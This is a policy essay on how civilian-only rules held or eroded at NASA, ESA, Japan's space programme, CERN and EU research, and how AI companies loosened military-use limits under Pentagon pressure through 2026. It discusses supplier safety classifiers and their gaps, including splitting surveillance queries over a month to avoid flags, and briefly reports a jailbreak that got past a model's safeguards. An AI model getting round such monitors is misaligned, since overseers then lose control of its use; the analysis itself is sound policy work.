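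The U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose* still contains the 1958 division between civilian and military space work, almost word for word. The division is weaker than its survival suggests, because the president, who commands the armed forces, also settles disputes about it. The act determines which agency does a job, and Congress never meant it to prevent the government from doing the job.

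### What "peaceful" means in space

The 1958 act also declared that space activities should serve "peaceful purposes", although the same section assigned some of them to the Pentagon. American officials soon said that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive. In December 1962 Senator Albert Gore told the United Nations that space activities should be judged by whether they were consistent with the UN Charter, not by whether they were military.

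The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gave the word "peaceful" legal weight. Article IV, as printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, forbids members to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes", which rules out military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, though soldiers may do scientific work. The treaty does not reserve the empty space around them for peaceful purposes alone, so governments can lawfully fly reconnaissance satellites. Their later attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons failed.

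Cheng (1983) argued in *The Legal Status of Outer Space and Relevant Issues* that the American reading of "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" was needless, wrong and dangerous. It was needless because the Outer Space Treaty never limited orbit to peaceful uses, so the United States could fly military satellites without redefining the word. It was wrong because the UN Charter already outlaws aggression everywhere, so a promise to use the Moon only for "non-aggressive" purposes would add nothing. The Antarctic Treaty, on which the Moon clause drew, also makes clear that peaceful use excludes military measures.

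The word "peaceful" also appears in the conditions of sale for nuclear trade. Cheng pointed out that if it meant only "non-aggressive", a country that had made a bomb with foreign help could call the bomb non-aggressive and claim to have met those conditions, much as India had called its 1974 device peaceful.

Supporters of the American reading can point to decades of military satellites that other governments have tolerated. Venkatachalam (2021), in *What does it take to violate Article IV*, accepts that this tolerance could show international agreement, but objects that it concerns satellites in orbit, while the treaty sets a higher standard for the Moon. Cheng also thought the lack of protest proved little, since the satellites broke no rule and other governments had no reason to object.

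Cheng rejected the more practical defence that nobody can separate military from civilian activity in space, arguing that officials do so under the 1958 act whenever they divide work between NASA and the Pentagon. He also borrowed a test from a 1924 ruling on war damage. The taxis that carried French reserves to the front in September 1914 became military when the governor of Paris requisitioned them, and civilian again when their owners got them back. By this test the document summariser is civilian in the hospital and military in the intelligence unit. The answer is clear for each use, but whoever applies the test has to know who is using the summariser.

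### Europe keeps the words and changes the reading

Ten countries founded the European Space Agency (ESA) in 1975, and it now has 23 members. Its convention commits them to cooperate in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". The agency avoided any connection with military space programmes for most of its history, according to Breaking Defense's *In historic shift, ESA poised to take on defense role* (2025). Johann-Dietrich Wörner, its head in 2019, told a conference in Helsinki that he would normally agree that defence is peaceful, the Jersey Evening Post reported. But he said the members had "a rather radical interpretation" of the convention's phrase, so the agency did not work on any military project.

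Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American policy changed the members' minds. In June 2025 they passed a resolution allowing the agency to prepare a programme called European Resilience from Space (ESA, 2025). It would start by pooling frequent, detailed satellite images, then add navigation and communications. ESA (2025) said that in November ministers gave it a clear mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes", and called this a historic change. Payload's *ESA keeps the door open for more defense funding* reports that members pledged €1.2 billion of the €1.35 billion ESA had asked for, and that the agency hoped to raise at least another €250 million from defence ministries.

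ESA's convention did not change. Space4Peace's *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, a reposted news report, quotes Wörner's successor, Josef Aschbacher, as saying that no amendment was necessary because members now read "peaceful purposes" as covering defence. He said the best proof was that the members had asked him to propose the programme. In 2026, Parsonson, of the European space policy blog *Europe in Space*, asked ESA about this, and the agency answered that it and its members had "consistently" understood the phrase to forbid only aggression.

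That is hard to reconcile with what Wörner said in 2019. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson interviewed, partly reconciles the two. She says ESA stayed out of security and defence in its early years but has accepted some such work for at least the last twenty. Galileo, the satellite navigation system that ESA developed for the European Union, has an encrypted signal for governments, which their armed forces can use. ESA had therefore long built things that armies could use, but it did not take on defence as a purpose in its own right until 2025.

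Aschbacher says that ESA does not intend to operate military satellites and that each member can decide whether to join the resilience programme. Parsonson is more worried about what the new work may crowd out. Members pledged about €167 million for one part of the programme that needed €100 million, but only €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion that ESA wanted for human and robotic exploration. Exploration brings few commercial returns, so its funding might have fallen short anyway. The science budget is safer because members must contribute to it, largely in proportion to national income. At the same November meeting, they agreed to raise it by 3.5% a year above inflation.

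### Japan replaces its rule

Japan once had the strictest rule of the space powers discussed here. In May 1969, as the government was setting up its main space agency, the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, resolved that the country would use space exclusively for peaceful purposes. According to *Transformation of Japanese Space Policy*, officials took "peaceful" to mean non-military, in orbit as well as on the Moon, in keeping with the article of the constitution that renounces war.

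The rule did restrain the state, although the government loosened it in 1985 to let the armed forces use types of satellite already in general use. After North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, the government built its own intelligence satellites. It launched the first in 2003 but still limited their performance to what was generally available. Tansa's *Buying Policy*, an investigation into business lobbying, quotes a 2006 policy paper by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, that called the 1969 resolution an "obstacle" and complained that the satellites might not have reached their full potential.

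Japan's Diet passed the Basic Space Law on 21 May 2008, and it took effect that August ("The World and Japan" Database, *Basic Space Law*, 2008). The law allows Japan to use space in ways that contribute to national security. Analysts in SpaceWar's *Japan Parliament Approves Law On Space Use* (2008) called this a move from "non-military" to "non-aggression" and said it would allow the armed forces to launch their own surveillance and early-warning satellites. The Japan Times' *New space policy result of regional tensions* (2008) reports that lawmakers avoided discussing whether the law was constitutional. In 2012, according to SpaceNews, legislation removed the article that had kept the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) out of military programmes.

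Japan's strict wording delayed the shift toward military use and made it visible. For 39 years, Japanese officials who wanted a military satellite had to justify it as non-military, and lawmakers had to vote to remove that requirement. ESA's shift required no vote to amend its convention, although its members did vote on the funding. But the Japanese rule was only a resolution, so an ordinary majority could override it once lawmakers felt threatened by North Korea's missiles and China's growing military presence in space.

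### Laboratories and universities

CERN has had a ban on work for military requirements since 1953. The ban is harder to reinterpret than a promise of "peaceful" purposes, because a defensive weapon might be called peaceful but still meets a military requirement. Every member state would have to accept an amendment. The laboratory's partners also have reason to watch one another, since India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, are both associate members. In response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the members ended Russia's cooperation agreement in 2024 but did not change the laboratory's own work.

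But CERN has faced little of the pressure that ESA and Japan faced. Its founders limited it to pure and fundamental research, and its discoveries in particle physics have had no urgent military use. We can't tell from its record whether the same sentence would have kept a laboratory civilian if armies had wanted what it made.

The European Union's research programme is a harder test, because it funds work on robots, materials, computing and AI. The 2021 regulation behind the current programme, Horizon Europe, requires research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications", and a separate European Defence Fund pays for military work. The rule applies to a project's aim, so a team can develop a drone that searches for earthquake survivors even if an army might later buy it. Applicants describe their own purpose, and most have no reason to mention a military one.

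In January 2024 the European Commission published a paper on whether to relax the rule, arguing that the strict division made it harder for civilian and defence research to build on each other. University associations mostly wanted to keep the civilian focus, partly because they feared that defence work would bring secrecy and shut out foreign partners. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €175 billion successor programme for 2028 to 2034 that would also be open to dual-use projects. As in Japan, the rule was worded precisely, so the Commission had to ask legislators to change it.

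German civil clauses have less protection than either. A university senate usually adopts one, and a state parliament can overrule it. In 2012, for example, the Technical University of Darmstadt committed its research and teaching to peaceful aims and civilian purposes. North Rhine-Westphalia added a similar duty to its higher education law in 2014, and a new government removed it in 2019. Bremen still requires its universities to have a civil clause.

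Bavaria, by contrast, passed a law in 2024 to support the German armed forces. It forbids universities to restrict research to civilian uses and lets the state government oblige them to cooperate with the armed forces where national security requires it. Supporters say that such restrictions, known as civil clauses, stop individual researchers from choosing to work on defence. Opponents answer that the law takes the choice away from the university, and that ordering a university to cooperate is harder to reconcile with academic freedom than letting it refuse. Both have a point, but the clauses were already weak in practice, because the German constitution protects each researcher's freedom and a university senate could hardly discipline a professor for accepting a defence contract.

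### Which features lasted

| Institution | Narrow scientific purpose | Several member states | Military value of its work | Civilian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Yes | Yes | Little | Unchanged since 1953 |
| NASA | No | No | High | Same wording since 1958, with much military cooperation |
| ESA | No | Yes | High | Same wording, but members added defence in 2025 |
| Japan's space programme | No | No | High | Replaced in 2008 |
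| EU research programme | No | Yes | Mixed | Commission proposed relaxing it in 2025 |
| Bavarian universities | No | No | Mixed | Forbidden since 2024 |

CERN is the only institution in the table whose rule has neither changed nor faced a serious challenge. It is also the only one with a narrow purpose and the only one whose work has little military value. We can't tell from one case which of these traits protected it. The two usually go together, since an institution that studies only one remote subject is unlikely to produce much that an army can use.

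ESA's programmes offer a better comparison, because they share a charter, a membership and a director. The defence money went to satellite images, navigation and communications. Parsonson counts nine main programmes and thinks only science and exploration have little or no military use. Neither took on a defence role, but only science, which had compulsory funding, was hard for governments to cut. Low military value seems to have kept programmes civilian, but it did not guarantee their funding.

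Multinational membership did less to keep ESA civilian than one might hope. It protects an institution when members distrust each other or disagree about the threat, and ESA's members came to agree about Russia. Membership did let a neutral country decline to pay for the resilience programme while staying in the others, an option American and Japanese taxpayers did not have.

Open publication helped keep NASA's science from becoming secret military work, but it also gave armies the results. This problem would be greater for a civilian AI laboratory. Suppose that several governments founded one with a charter worded like CERN's, and that it built the document summariser. If it published the weights, as CERN publishes its physics, the intelligence unit would download the model even if the laboratory refused every military contract. If it kept the weights secret, its member governments would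 sooner or later ask for access for their armed forces. The laboratory would then be in ESA's position, with a product of high military value and members who can decide together what the charter means. AI companies can change their rules even more easily, because they have no treaty to amend.

Someone who cares mainly about civilian benefits may think these shifts matter little. NASA reached the Moon with the help of a spy camera, and its weather and Landsat satellites served farmers and forecasters throughout the years of secret cooperation. At the meeting where ESA's members gave the agency its defence mandate, they also raised its science budget, which will help to develop technology for a planned mission to look for life on one of Saturn's moons. An institution's civilian benefits seem to depend more on steady funding than on strict separation from military work.

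The record supports much of this reply, though military involvement also affected the benefits themselves. Civilian scientists worked for years under limits on how clearly NASA could photograph the Earth. Military requirements made the Shuttle bigger than its civilian missions needed. NASA and the Pentagon had both come to depend on it, so the Challenger accident in 1986 delayed launches for both. The reply also doesn't help those who relied on the separation itself, such as an engineer who joined a civilian agency to avoid weapons work or a partner country that supplied data on the understanding that the agency was civilian.

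## How AI companies' rules on military use have changed

An AI company can change its usage policy without outside approval, whereas Japan needed a vote in parliament to drop its civilian space rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their limits on military work between January 2024 and February 2025. The Pentagon then began to set the terms itself, and by May 2026 it had agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks.

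### Google's 2018 pledge

Google wrote the best-known early rules after a dispute over Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven targeting system. Thousands of employees objected to the programme's use of Google's AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) describes months of debate inside the company. According to AP, Google published the rules in June 2018, days after confirming that it would not renew the contract.

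Google called the principles "concrete standards" and listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to do so
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
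- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

In the same post, Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Its rules excluded some uses rather than military customers altogether, and the wording gave the company a lot of discretion. The rule on weapons would plainly have barred a missile guidance system but not the document summariser, whose principal purpose is to shorten documents, even if a commander later uses a summary to decide whom to strike. The rule on surveillance was looser still, since governments have agreed on few norms about spying on one another.

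Google also said it would consider how closely it was involved in a use, and whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. That distinction is sensible for a company with millions of customers, but it puts the least scrutiny on general-purpose products, the kind AI companies now sell to armies.

The pledge lasted until 4 February 2025, when Google published new principles without the list of forbidden applications. Google now commits to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This preserves the most general of the four promises in some form, but the two that named weapons and surveillance are gone. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

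### Deleted bans and special exceptions

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the forbidden activities with a high risk of physical harm. The company then replaced the list with a shorter rule against using its service to harm people, which still mentioned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. The old policy would have excluded a military intelligence unit because its work was military. Under the new one, the unit could summarise intercepts unless that counted as harming people or using a weapon.

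Anthropic and Meta kept their general rules and made exceptions for governments. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, which its ordinary policy did not allow. It still banned those agencies from using Claude for designing weapons, domestic surveillance and disinformation.

Meta's exception was broader. The company publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence that forbids military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 it said that American defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama despite the ban. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. Because the weights are public, Meta had no practical way to keep other countries' militaries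 from using the model.

| Company and date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No weapons development, no "military and warfare" uses | No use of the service to develop weapons or harm people |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Same policy, but selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage uses of Llama | Same licence, but US defence agencies and their contractors are exempt |
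| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of forbidden uses, and a general commitment to human oversight and international law |

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Tillipman describes Anthropic's as a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement. Such agreements fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, so the two sides negotiate the limits on use themselves. Anthropic says that its Pentagon contracts have never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In 2025 a company could still sell to the armed forces while keeping its own list of forbidden uses.

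### The memo of January 2026

Hegseth ended that arrangement on 9 January 2026. In a Department of War memorandum, he ordered "any lawful use" terms and said the armed forces must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The order appears under a heading on replacing "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". His 180-day deadline passed on 8 July.

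Tillipman thinks the phrase about usage policy constraints could apply to more than contracts. A supplier can limit a model by writing a rule, training the model to refuse certain requests, or running a filter that blocks them. An official could interpret Hegseth's words as ruling out all three. Defense One (2026) interpreted the order to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one.

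Other parts of the memo show why Hegseth had little patience for case-by-case exceptions. He wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of models not behaving as their makers or users intend. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

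Before the order, an officer who wanted to use a model in a new way might have needed an exception from the supplier. Under "any lawful use" the officer can go ahead without one, and a supplier that wants a limit has to win it in negotiation. Tillipman adds that the supplier must then defend the limit once the model is in service.

### OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI was the first company to publish terms negotiated under the new policy, though it released only extracts from the contract. It announced the deal on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop its two limits. Altman later called the deal "rushed".

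OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, with some restrictions. The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The strength of this restriction therefore depends on how much human control the rules already require. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer could meet that standard by deciding when and where to release a weapon, without approving each shot. Anthropic's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons would have applied regardless of what the policy required.

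OpenAI says its technology cannot power autonomous weapons under this agreement because its models run only in the cloud, and such a weapon would need a model on board. OpenAI may well be right, but then the protection comes from where the models run, and the clause adds little.

The meaning of "direct" also matters in another Pentagon project. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI joined a team competing for a $100 million prize to develop drone swarms that respond to spoken orders. Its models would translate a commander's words into digital instructions for the drones. The company says this is consistent with its usage policy. Translating orders does not involve choosing targets, but the drones would act on the translation, so an error could send them to the wrong place.

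The surveillance clause has changed once already. The first version said the system would not be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" several laws on intelligence. Critics could fairly ask what would count as constrained monitoring. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and specified that this ban covers tracking people with commercially acquired data.

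The added wording is an improvement because it addresses the purchases of phone location records that the ACLU and CDT describe, which the law mostly does not restrict. However, it protects only Americans, and Tillipman finds two weaknesses in it.

One is the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", followed by a list that includes the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The phrase could reinforce the ban or make it conditional on what those laws forbid. Tillipman favours the second reading, because the limits in the rest of the published text are also defined by existing law and Pentagon policy. On that reading, the clause does not stop a programme that government lawyers decide is legal.

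The other is the word "intentionally". The intelligence unit could load 10,000 messages intercepted abroad, some of them from Americans who wrote to a foreign target, and ask the summariser for a paragraph on everyone who appears in them. The unit would then have profiles of those Americans, although it set out to study foreigners, and its lawyers could say that it never intended any domestic surveillance. The second added sentence doesn't help much, because it forbids only "deliberate" tracking. Tillipman thinks the parties could fix this by defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable results, or by setting separate rules for them.

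OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so the agreement would not loosen if the government later adopted a looser policy. The contract extracts give a date for the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, in the sentence about testing, but the sentence that depends on "Department policy" gives no date. Tillipman says outsiders cannot judge how the contract freezes the rules without the full text. This matters because Hegseth's memo also ordered officials to bring the department's existing AI guidance into line with his strategy.

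OpenAI also says it was assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use its services without a new agreement, but this assurance is not in the wording it quoted. If the assurance holds and the intelligence unit in the example belongs to one of those agencies, the unit could not use OpenAI's model under this contract. It is less clear whether a smaller unit inside an army division counts as an intelligence agency.

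### Google and the other suppliers

Google signed two months later, on looser terms. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms.

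A Google spokesperson said the company still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the statement would not rule out supervised mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

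The day before news of the deal broke, more than 600 employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that the company might never learn of harmful uses on classified systems, or be able to stop them. A staff protest in 2018 had led Google to give up a contract and publish its principles, but in 2026 the company signed the deal.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI, would supply AI for its classified networks. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* says it was unclear whether the agreements changed much for Microsoft and Amazon, which had long worked on classified systems. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection were new to such work, and both make models that anyone can download. Michael, the Pentagon's technology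 chief, wants such models as an American alternative to Chinese ones. They also make the Pentagon less dependent on suppliers, since a developer cannot withdraw a model that the Pentagon already has on its own machines.

xAI had agreed to its deal in February. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe a plan to put its Grok model on both classified and unclassified networks. Hegseth announced the plan at SpaceX. AP gives no contract wording for xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia or Reflection, but a person familiar with one company's agreement told the agency about two of its limits.

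The table compares the limits that companies or reporters have described. The entries for OpenAI follow Tillipman's view of who interprets the clauses.

| Terms | What they rule out | Standard | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's principles, 2018 | Weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms | Google's own wording and international norms | Google |
| Anthropic's proposed terms, 2026 | Mass domestic surveillance, fully autonomous weapons | The contract itself | Anthropic, which would keep the power to enforce them |
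| OpenAI's weapons clause, February 2026 | Independently directing autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Law, regulation and Pentagon policy | The Pentagon |
| OpenAI's surveillance clause, March 2026 | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | "Applicable laws" | The Pentagon |
| Google's agreement, April 2026 | By Google's account, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | "Any lawful government purpose" | The Pentagon, with no veto for Google |
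| One unnamed company's agreement, May 2026 | Autonomous or semi-autonomous missions without human oversight, and uses that conflict with civil liberties | Constitutional rights | Not reported |

The subjects of these limits have hardly changed since 2018, as every set that names its subjects includes weapons and surveillance. The main change is in who decides whether a particular use breaks the rules. Google decided for itself in 2018, but the Pentagon now decides for Google and, if Tillipman is right, for OpenAI. Companies can therefore truthfully say they still have red lines, but the Pentagon, which those lines were meant to restrain, interprets them first.

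### The same term in civilian purchasing

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to extend the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. As Tillipman reported, it would also have banned refusing requests because of a supplier's policies.

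GSA said that its draft ban on refusals did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A company would have had to switch off a filter that blocked some requests, but it could apparently have kept using a model that had learned in training to decline them. The draft also required suppliers to report any change that weakened their safety guardrails. GSA seems to have wanted suppliers to have guardrails, as long as their own policies never stopped an official from getting an answer.

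Suppliers objected to these and other terms in the draft, including a ban on all foreign components. On 17 June GSA published a new version without the "any lawful" licence or the ban on refusals. The government could now use a model only for the work described in the contract (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The licence covered only the commercially available features needed for that work (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). If a government hospital bought the document summariser for patient records under these terms, the purchase would not entitle another agency to use it on intercepts.

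GSA then issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause applies from 19 October and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Will does not list the return of either term among the changes since June. The government can suspend a model at any time, and suppliers must report within seven days any changes that weaken guardrails. A formal rule, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

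The final clause overrides a supplier's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The government's terms therefore prevail on subjects the clause covers, such as who owns government data, but this power is much weaker than a right to every lawful use. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

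GSA gave way on a demand that the Pentagon had imposed on several of the same companies. GSA published its draft, so the whole industry could object to the same text at once, while the Pentagon dealt with suppliers privately and one at a time, each knowing that a rival might accept what it refused. The Pentagon also cared more about the outcome, since a civilian agency rarely needs a use that a supplier's policy forbids.

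### Why the rules loosened

The Pentagon awards were a small financial incentive compared with the sums these companies were raising. Anthropic's was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Bloomberg reports that the company raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026 and that OpenAI announced $110 billion in funding the same month. A company could have turned down the award with little effect on its finances. The indirect stakes were larger, because both companies hoped to go public within the year, and a hostile government can frighten investors and other customers.

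Government pressure explains what happened in 2026 well. Hegseth required the new terms, and the Pentagon punished the one company that openly refused them. But government pressure cannot explain the earlier changes. OpenAI dropped its military ban two years before the memo, under a different president, and Anthropic and Meta made their exceptions that same year. Google removed its pledges eleven months before the memo, though only two weeks after President Trump returned to office.

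The companies mostly cite security as the reason for the changes. OpenAI says that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" as potential adversaries adopt the technology, and Google's executives gave a similar reason in 2025. This explanation is plausible, although companies have an interest in giving it. The members of the European Space Agency, who had no investors, also changed their minds about defence work after Russia invaded Ukraine. A company can believe more strongly in national defence and still keep some limits. Anthropic shares that belief and sold to the armed forces early, but it refused two uses.

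Competition helps explain why companies with similar red lines accepted weaker limits. Michael told CNBC that when one partner would not work on the Pentagon's terms, he "made sure that we had multiple different providers". After that, no single supplier's refusal could do the Pentagon much harm. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, which might have set a minimum standard, but Google's terms two months later were reportedly weaker.

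The early bans also required AI companies to give up little business. When OpenAI forbade military uses, its models were too unreliable for most of them, so the rule lost it few customers. Similarly, many governments that gave up germ weapons had little use for them, and no army urgently wanted CERN's physics. By 2026 the models were helping to plan strikes, and keeping the old rule would have meant refusing a customer that badly wanted the product. I don't think this fully explains the change, because in 2018 Google gave up a contract that the Pentagon wanted. But Google was then one supplier of a narrow tool, and its staff were united enough to make the contract more trouble than it was worth.

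## Can a supplier see and stop a use it has forbidden?

A limit on military use does little unless the supplier can notice a breach and act on it. Whether it can depends mostly on who operates the computers that hold the model.

| Route to the army | What the supplier can see | What it can block | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own cloud service | Requests and answers, where contract and secrecy rules allow | Single requests or a whole account | Future access, but not answers already given |
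| Integrator's platform | Mostly what the integrator tells it | Little, unless the supplier also hosts the model | Its contract with the integrator |
| Isolated classified network | Nothing directly | Only what it trained the model to refuse before delivery | Nothing in the installed copy |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Only trained refusals, which the user can remove | Nothing |

### Models on the supplier's own servers

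OpenAI runs filters, which it calls its safety stack, around the Pentagon's cloud-hosted models. They include classifiers, which score text for signs of a forbidden use. If an officer asks for a list of everyone who attended a protest in Chicago, a classifier can give the request a high score, and the system can then withhold the answer or alert staff. OpenAI says that running and updating these classifiers lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. By contrast, it says, some other laboratories have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

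This design gives a supplier more control than any other route, because it can stop a request before the user gets an answer. But a classifier works from text, which often doesn't show whether a use is forbidden. Suppose the intelligence unit sends the summariser 10,000 intercepted messages. A classifier could detect American phone numbers in them, but not whether a court had approved the collection or whether an analyst would later file the summaries under people's names. An analyst could also ask about 300 Americans one at a time over a month, and each request would look like routine work on a foreign target.

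Somebody also has to review the alerts. If the unit makes 5,000 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, reviewers would face about 50 false alarms daily. A higher threshold for alerts would reduce false alarms but let more forbidden requests through. OpenAI's announcement omits error rates, staff numbers, and what the company's cleared engineers and researchers may read or whom they may tell. Their access depends on clearances that the government grants and can withdraw.

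A supplier that hosts a model can at least switch it off quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic shut down access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government placed export controls on them, as Masnick (2026) reports on the technology site Techdirt. The episode began with a jailbreak, even though Anthropic had given Fable 5 extra safeguards, including one that passed suspicious requests to a weaker model. A supplier therefore can't count on its own filters to hold.

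### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit in 2025 shows that a cloud provider can withdraw services from a military customer. In August, The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

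Smith said the company had not looked at the customer's data, because its privacy commitments forbid that. Its investigators relied on Microsoft's business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself. Earlier that year, Microsoft had announced that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

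Microsoft could therefore see how much storage its customer used but not what was in it, and it needed journalists to tell it where to look. It could end particular services while keeping others, such as cybersecurity. It could undo very little, because the unit, according to the Guardian, had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. The cut-off denied the unit a convenient supplier and probably embarrassed it, but the unit could continue the surveillance without Microsoft.

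The customer was also a ministry of a foreign government. An American company that did the same to the Pentagon would be confronting the government that regulates it.

### Inside another company's system

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has accessed Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir's Maven system. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in Maven during the war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the armed forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

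One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei, whose company built Claude, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, the model had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

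Nobody has shown that the strike broke Anthropic's rules. Formally, its ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover a strike that a person approved from a list. But an officer who approves a target every ten seconds without opening the file is hardly deciding anything. To find out whether the officer made a real decision, Anthropic would need to know what Claude wrote, what the officer saw and how long the officer looked. If records of this exist, they are in systems that Palantir and the Pentagon control.

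A developer without access to such records can only ask how its model was used, and when Anthropic did so, the question was held against it. American forces reportedly used Claude through Palantir in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used, and the question alarmed the Pentagon, according to Scientific American. Anthropic disputes that the executive meant to signal disapproval, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the question among his reasons for excluding Anthropic. He wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

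If suppliers conclude from this episode that asking about past use looks like a threat to withdraw, they will probably ask less often. That would weaken the only kind of monitoring available to a company that supplies an integrator.

### On an isolated classified network

The best evidence about classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's work with government, described in a sworn declaration how Claude operates on those networks. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on his declaration for the undisputed facts in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*.

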